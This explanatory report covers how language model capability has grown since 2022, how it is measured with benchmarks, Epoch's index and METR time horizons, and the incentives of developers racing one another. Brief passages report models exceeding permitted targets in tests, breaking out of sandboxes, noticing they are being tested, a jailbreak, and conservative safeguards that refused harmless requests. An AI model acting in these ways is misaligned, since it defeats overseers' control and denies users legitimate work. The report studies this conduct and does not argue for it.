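# How Language Models Have Improved Since 2022, and What the Pace Does to Their Developers' Incentives

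## What is a language model's capability, and who competes to improve it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text in reply to a request. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which now also write software, search the web and operate other programs. The San Francisco company OpenAI introduced language models to a mass public when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. No such system could then reliably pass licensing exams in law or medicine, or write working software from a simple request. By early 2026 the leading ones could do both, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

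Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they compete for many of the same customers. The speed of improvement therefore affects both what the models can do and how much their developers gain by hurrying. Measuring the models is difficult but possible. It is harder to tell whether the pace caused a company's conduct, because the company may have several other reasons to move fast.

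### How developers make a model and how people use it

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called the model's weights. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network pick out which parts of the input matter most for producing the next word.

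Developers first collect text and other data from across the internet, filter it and remove duplicates. In the next and largest stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous number of passages and predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at each point. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a "base model", which holds a great deal of information but only continues the text it receives.

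Fine-tuning turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model's attempts are scored and training strengthens the better-scored behaviour. Sometimes people do the scoring by comparing answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do it by checking the result or running the code, which allows far more practice than people could supervise. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 every major general-purpose model went through RL to improve its reasoning. Developers who start behind can catch up more cheaply through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Distillation cannot by itself advance the best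 existing capability, but it spreads that capability quickly, sometimes against the wishes of the teacher's owner.

A user gives the finished model a prompt, which is a written request with any documents attached, and the model writes its reply one token at a time. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer fluently. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on a coffee bean. The intermediate steps use extra computing power for each question, so developers often let users choose how much "effort" the model spends.

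A model becomes an agent when it has tools, such as a web browser, a memory file or a programming environment, and software that lets it act, look at the result and act again. One model can also direct many copies of itself. In a test by Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, the model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026).

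### What "capability" means

A language model's capability is what it can do when someone gives it a task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical definition on which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Nobody can observe that directly. Testers see only how a model performs on a particular occasion, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading too much into a single pass or failure. A model may fail because it cannot put its answer into the required format, just as a child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because the wording confuses her.

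Researchers deal with this by treating capability as a hidden quantity and inferring it from many results. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the model under test, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability overtakes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. With a = 1, a model two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time and a model two units below it about 12%. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates one general ability from many tests, much as an IQ test does. This is a simplification, since models are still better at some tasks than others, and a specialised model can get a low general score while excelling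 in its own field.

Because only performance is visible, a claim about capability needs its conditions attached. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model of September 2026, shows how much they can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its tasks are unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The foundation that runs it ran Astra through two "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. These are the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

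| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All the runs used the same model. Under the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. Once the model could keep its earlier reasoning, effort hardly affected the score, and the best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. OpenAI had made a similar point about an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its models' scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a large effect too. ARC Prize now publishes both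 scores. The Standard score is suited to comparing companies' models, because every model uses the same interface. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

Tools also change results. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, which its makers chose so that a quick internet search would not answer them, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still scored higher with tools (57.9%) than without them (49.8%), The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* reports.

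A model can also have an ability without showing it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed on every repeated try and on closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of such a drop is arithmetic, because a model that succeeds 97% of the time will succeed four times in a row only about 89% of the time if its failures are independent. The stricter measure is the relevant one for someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a long job.

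A model may also fail at something well within its ability because of a tendency, or "propensity". In an example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a model with a propensity for red picks a red pot holding $100 over a blue pot holding $101, even though it can tell which sum is larger. Refusals cause a similar problem for testers. Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards block many questions about biology and hacking, refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Across independent tests, it ranked at or near the top when an older model answered the questions it refused, but its ranking dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures.

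A model's usefulness at work is even harder to measure with a test. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later version, reports scores of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects from real freelance work. The two scores are on different scales, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of anything. But it is consistent with what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's practical value or its risks.

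A model's safety depends on how much harm it does or helps others do, and it can improve or worsen as capability grows. OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 broke out of a deliberately weakened test environment far less often than Mythos 5 had. But Mythos 5.2 also rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, a skill that helps attackers as well as defenders. It also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic concedes makes its behaviour outside tests harder to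 predict.

### The developers, their income and their incentives

A frontier model is one at or near the highest measured capability at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and is far from one now. The companies that train frontier models are called developers, or "labs". OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, depend mainly on selling AI. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can pay for AI research with advertising revenue. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models. DeepSeek is the best known of several Chinese developers. Another is Moonshot AI, and the newsletter Smol AI has described its Kimi K3 model as a significant frontier contender.

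Individuals and offices pay for subscriptions. OpenAI's more expensive ChatGPT plans cost $200 and $500 a month, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Programmers who build a model into their own products pay by the token, through an application programming interface (API). In November 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its top general model by 20%, to $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. Eight days later OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. At those rates a job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $2.40. The same job can still cost much more on one model than on another with equal token prices, because models need different numbers of tokens to do it.

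Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, resell the models to business customers. Anthropic sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI agreed in October 2026 to sell through Google's cloud too, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. As a result, Google now earns money from both of its main rivals.

An incentive is what a firm or an employee gains or loses by acting sooner, later or more carefully. A firm that launches early may win customers and investors, but it may also face a security failure or a government order that a few more weeks of testing would have prevented. An employee who owns shares in the company may profit from a launch, and may lose standing by raising a concern that delays it. A firm can have strong reasons to hurry and still wait. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly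 declared a "code red" and moved teams from other projects to speed up development after Google launched Gemini 3, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 AI model with improved capabilities*. Often a firm's response mixes speed with caution. Anthropic said that to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly" it had set the safeguards conservatively, knowing that they would block some of its customers' harmless requests, as Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reported.

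### Four ways to make a model available

In a **general release**, anyone who pays can use the model, and often people can use it for free. The weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners, so the developer can change or withdraw the model. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it, when the US government demanded this because of a jailbreak (a way of getting around the safeguards). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the episode in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored access.

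In a **limited release**, a developer gives only chosen users access to a model. Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with selected partners, including Apple and NVIDIA, so they could strengthen their software against attack. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a select group of customers before making it more widely available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A developer can also combine general and limited release. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and organisations must pass a verification programme to get Mythos 5.2.

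A developer that releases a model with **open weights** publishes the weights themselves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. This benefits researchers and smaller companies, but the developer cannot take the weights back, and users can remove the safeguards or run the model where nobody monitors it.

**Internal deployment** is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without releasing it publicly. Outsiders know least about this. Mowshowitz noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it was already using a further, unreleased model internally. The best public model may therefore be less capable than the best model its developer has.

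### Turning points, 2022 to 2026

Dates refer to public announcements. A general release can come months after a limited one, though the gap may be short. A Mythos-class model reached the public nine weeks after Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), which reported the preview model's tests and risks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
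| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a large step up in exams and programming |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta publishes the weights of Llama 2 and permits most commercial use |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI previews o1, which brings reasoning models to a wide public |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1, a reasoning model close to o1 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Google launches Gemini 3 |
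| December 2025 | OpenAI responds with GPT-5.2 |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, for selected partners only |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, first to selected customers |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol |

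## How can scores from different tests and years be compared?

A benchmark separates two models only if at least one of them scores between its floor and its ceiling. The floor is the score a model with no relevant ability would get. It is zero on a test with open answers and about 25%, from guessing, on a test with four options per question. The ceiling is near 100%, or a little lower if the test contains errors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, so their scores would not show which is better. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models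 score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them.

The faster models improve, the sooner they saturate a benchmark. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. MMLU, published in 2020, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly in March 2023. GPQA was published later that year. Its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 answered fewer than 40% of those correctly, but by the end of 2025 the best models were getting about 90% right. Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025. Its makers kept only questions that the best models of the day failed (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*), so every model initially scored near zero.

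Scores from different tests can't be compared directly, because each test has its own scale. GPT-4 led MMLU in 2023 with 86%, and Claude Fable 5.2 led Humanity's Last Exam in 2026 with 74%, although the later model is far more capable. Because each new test starts a new scale, there is "nothing to draw a long-term trend line on", as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* puts it. Two organisations have built scales that outlast any single test. Epoch AI links tests through the models that have taken more than one of them. METR, a research nonprofit, rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it.

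### Linking tests through the models they share

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI compares it to chess ratings, which can describe the strength of a player and also the difficulty of a puzzle. Each model m has a capability, C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. Together they predict the model's score:

expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

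Ho and colleagues use the same formula from educational testing to predict the average score on a whole benchmark instead of success at one task. They chose averages because many benchmarks lack published results for each question.

The slope, which testing specialists call discrimination, varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark is therefore good at separating models of similar ability, but it stops being useful sooner. If the best models gained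 13 points a year, they would go from 20% to 80% in one year on ARC-AGI and in more than two and a half years on WeirdML.

A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. In the original study, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings. The missing scores matter little as long as enough models have scores on several benchmarks. The program isn't given release dates or the amount of computing power that went into each model, so a rising trend in the results does not come from an assumption that models improve with time.

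In a simple example of this linking, model A has taken only an easy test, model C has taken only a hard test, and model B has taken both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | – | 73% |

Suppose that both tests have a slope of 0.1, and choose 100 as the difficulty of the easy test. Turned round, the formula gives the distance between a model and a test:

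C_m − D_b = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α_b

1. Model A scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 100.
2. Model B scored 88% on the easy test. ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, and dividing by 0.1 gives 20 points, so B is at 120.
3. Model B scored 27% on the hard test, which puts B about 10 points below that test. The hard test's difficulty is therefore 130.
4. Model C scored 73% on the hard test, about 10 points above its difficulty, so C is at 140.

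Model C is therefore 40 points above model A, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that C would score about 98% on the easy test and A about 5% on the hard one. Neither test alone could have measured the distance between them.

The comparison in this example depends on model B. If B had scored 95% on the easy test, the estimates for B, the hard test and C would all have risen by more than 9 points, even though nobody had retested C. Epoch AI warns that a model's value on the real index may also shift slightly when new results for other models come in. The example also had to assume the slopes, because four scores are just enough to find three capabilities and one difficulty. The real calculation needs more overlap, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

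Ho and colleagues looked for the single set of values with the smallest squared errors. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the average with a 90% interval. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

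### What an ECI value means

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding ten points to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling all of these values and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water. These two values have no uncertainty because Epoch AI chose them, and the interval around any other model's value describes its position relative to those two.

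The scale has no maximum. It also has no natural zero, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a somewhat larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

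Rates of progress on this scale are likewise meaningful only relative to one another. A gain of 16 points a year means little by itself, because different reference models would have produced a different number. But if the best models gained 8 points in one year and 16 in the next, their rate of progress on this scale doubled, whichever reference models were used.

A single number can describe much of a model's capability, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found an average correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks give. But there are exceptions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, than their general capability predicted, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

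Anthropic also calculates its own ECI, which it introduced in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and which includes internal benchmarks, according to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic's values don't belong on the same chart as Epoch AI's because the underlying tests differ.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the unit is easy to understand. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in the study by Kwa and colleagues. The calculation has four steps.

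METR first assembles tasks that take people very different amounts of time. The original 170 came from three collections. One had 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. HCAST had 97 tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench had seven machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, while working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writing a program to do it takes 56 minutes. Each task has a program that scores the result.

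METR then times experts doing the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for success and speed. The study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timing, an expert estimates the length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the lengths in the current set are such estimates.

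These people had little background knowledge of the projects they worked on, so a "two-hour" task may take much less time for someone who knows the project well. METR once gave problems from its own software to both outside contractors and the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and on one problem they needed 81 minutes while a maintainer needed five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

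In the third step, the model attempts the same tasks as an agent, with tools and a limit on time and tokens. METR now makes six independent runs of each task, down from about eight in the original study. People check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR then counts each run as a success or a failure.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. Where h is the model's 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and β is the slope, the chance of success is:

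P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so the chance of success depends on how many times the task's length t would have to double to reach the horizon h. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance is one half. Statistical software finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that one kind of problem does not dominate.

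Take a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The curve then predicts:

| Time a human expert needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8, so the odds of success are four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than two hours. Two hours divided by 2^2.31, which is about 5, is 24 minutes. METR (2026) gives a general formula for any success rate p, h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The formula uses natural logarithms, so the slope β in this example is 0.87 instead of 0.6, and the result is also 24 minutes.

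The ratio of five is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR calculates both horizons from the same curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) notes that when a model gets better at tasks it completes only 20% of the time, the curve becomes flatter, which may lower the model's 80% horizon.

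In January 2026 METR published version 1.1 of the measure, with 228 tasks. It increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Under the new version, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes and the first GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, although neither model had changed. Comparisons between horizons should therefore use figures from the same version.

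### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need for a task, which serves as a measure of the task's difficulty. People often misread it as the time a model can work without supervision. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would try several versions.

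An agent can also run far longer than its horizon. It could spend days solving a thousand mathematics problems that each take a person an hour, but METR would count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work splits easily into independent pieces. For the same reason, the eight days that Claude Fable 5.2 spent coordinating agents on an operating system are a running time, which cannot be compared with a horizon unless someone estimates how long skilled people would have needed for the same work.

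A model's 50% horizon describes its average success across tasks of about that length, and its success rate on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which was around its horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether a second attempt at a particular task will help.

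A horizon is also specific to the kind of work that METR tested. When METR applied the method to tasks that require using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. An employer who needs work done correctly 98% of the time also cannot give a model every task shorter than its 50% horizon.

### How the two scales compare

Ho and colleagues compared the two measures across the models that had both, and found that capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. A straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in hours can therefore describe the same progress, and the steeper curve in hours is not evidence that progress is speeding up. Evidence of that would be an ECI line that bends upwards or a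 horizon doubling time that gets shorter.

The ECI covers more kinds of ability and does not use METR's tasks, but its values mean little to anyone who does not know the models. The horizon is easy to picture, but it is based mainly on software work and its scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

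Both scales can still saturate. Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks, but it depends on other people to build many of them. METR has no task longer than 30 hours. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Building longer tasks is expensive, and so is paying experts to spend a week on each one.

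### Other records of progress

Arena, which began in 2023 as the Chatbot Arena project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models by the preferences of their users. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

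R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. A model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of its contests, and one that leads by 400 should win about 91%. Two models that have never been compared directly can still be compared through shared opponents, much as the ECI compares models through shared tests. Ratings have no fixed ceiling because there is no answer key, and a better model can always win more votes. But the votes measure what people like, and a user may prefer a confident, well-presented answer to a correct one. The method also needs a steady supply of voters, whereas the ECI can reuse existing scores. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because the ECI's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

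Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, publishes an Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of scores on benchmarks the company runs itself under common conditions. The index is simpler than the ECI and easier to check, but it requires running every model on the same tests. When the company replaces saturated tests with harder ones, it starts a new version of the index, and scores from different versions are not comparable.

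Developers' system cards often have the earliest results and include tests that outsiders cannot run, but the developer chooses which results to publish. Epoch AI uses some scores from developers' reports and adds results from its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective reporting.

Stanford University's AI Index and the *International AI Safety Report* gather other people's measurements. The AI Index is published annually and also includes statistics on investment, research and law. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, focuses on what general-purpose models can do, the risks they pose and how to manage them. Both help readers find and interpret evidence, but they are published too rarely to keep up with a field in which leading companies release models every few weeks.

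Funders of these records sometimes have an interest in the results. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the ECI, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper, although Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

| Record | Who produces it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, a research nonprofit | Grants, donations and commissioned research |
| Time horizon | METR, a research nonprofit | Donors; developers provide free access to models |
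| Arena ratings | Arena, a company, from users' votes | Investors, and customers who buy evaluations |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis, a company | Mainly business customers |
| System cards | The developer of each model | The developer |
| AI Index | Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI | The university and sponsors, who have included Google and OpenAI |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Independent experts under Bengio | Mainly the British government |

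## How much have language models improved since 2022, and has the pace risen?

Between March 2023 and June 2026, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 126, for GPT-4, to 162, for Claude Fable 5. Over nearly the same period, METR's 50% time horizon rose from about four minutes to at least 16 hours. Both measures rose slowly until 2024 and much faster afterwards. The evidence that progress has sped up is good in programming and mathematics, which most of the tests cover, and much weaker elsewhere.

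### The record on the two long scales

| Model | Release or announcement | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
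| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

Most of the ECI values come from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. The value for GPT-3.5 comes from an older calculation, in which Epoch AI extended the index to pre-2023 models. Few benchmarks cover those models, so the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 is wide (104 to 122). The horizons of some older models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, come from METR's original set of tasks.

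The ECI record hardly moved for more than a year after GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, scored only four points higher, and the interval for GPT-4 (121 to 130) is wide enough that the real gap may have been close to zero. GPT-5 came out less than 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 20 points higher than it.

The index's formula can turn these points into test scores. For ARC-AGI, it predicts about 2% for GPT-4 and 97% for Fable 5. For WeirdML, which is equally difficult but where scores rise more gradually as models gain points, it predicts 18% and 80%.

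The time horizons span a far wider range, and they are less certain for the most recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, after only two months (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for the early Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

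As fewer test tasks remain hard for the models, their estimated horizons depend more on choices in the analysis. In March 2026, correcting a mistake in its curve fitting led METR to lower recent models' horizons by up to 20% and change older models' horizons less. These changes are small compared with the growth from minutes to hours, but large enough to affect comparisons between models released a few months apart.

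### Single tests and open problems

Scores on individual tests rose from near the floor to near the ceiling within two or three years. The best models reached about 90% on GPQA Diamond by the end of 2025. The rise on FrontierMath was starker. The best models solved under 2% of its problems when it appeared in November 2024, according to *FrontierMath* (Glazer, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026).

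The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 8% in early 2025 (Phan et al., 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026. Fable 5.2 had tools and the earlier models did not, but tools probably explain only a small part of the rise, since they added about eight points to Claude Opus 4.8's score. The starting point was also artificially low because of how the questions were chosen.

Open problems in mathematics provide evidence that no benchmark can. A model cannot have memorised the answer, because nobody knows it, and experts have already tried for years without finding it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The problem asks whether the equations for the flow of water and air can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*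 (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down, by producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof.

That came to as much as 880,000 hours of agent time, or about a century, so the result shows what a very large effort can achieve, not what a single request will produce. Credit for the result is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (Terence Tao, 2026) describes this proof, which needs no outside force and which they wrote with heavy use of AI.

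Another result concerns the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners constantly use to split signals into their frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for a signal of n numbers. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that, in the usual mathematical model of such calculations, about n√(log n) steps are enough and no method can use fewer, as Andreas Maier (2026) explained in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. For a million numbers, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. The practical saving may be much smaller than this suggests, or there may be none, because both formulas leave out constant factors.

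These results show that the upper limit of models' ability rose a great deal between 2022 and 2026. They don't show when it rose or how fast, because a problem is either solved or not, so there was no partial progress on the Millennium problems to plot in 2024. To find out whether progress sped up, researchers have to return to the long scales.

### Epoch AI's test of acceleration

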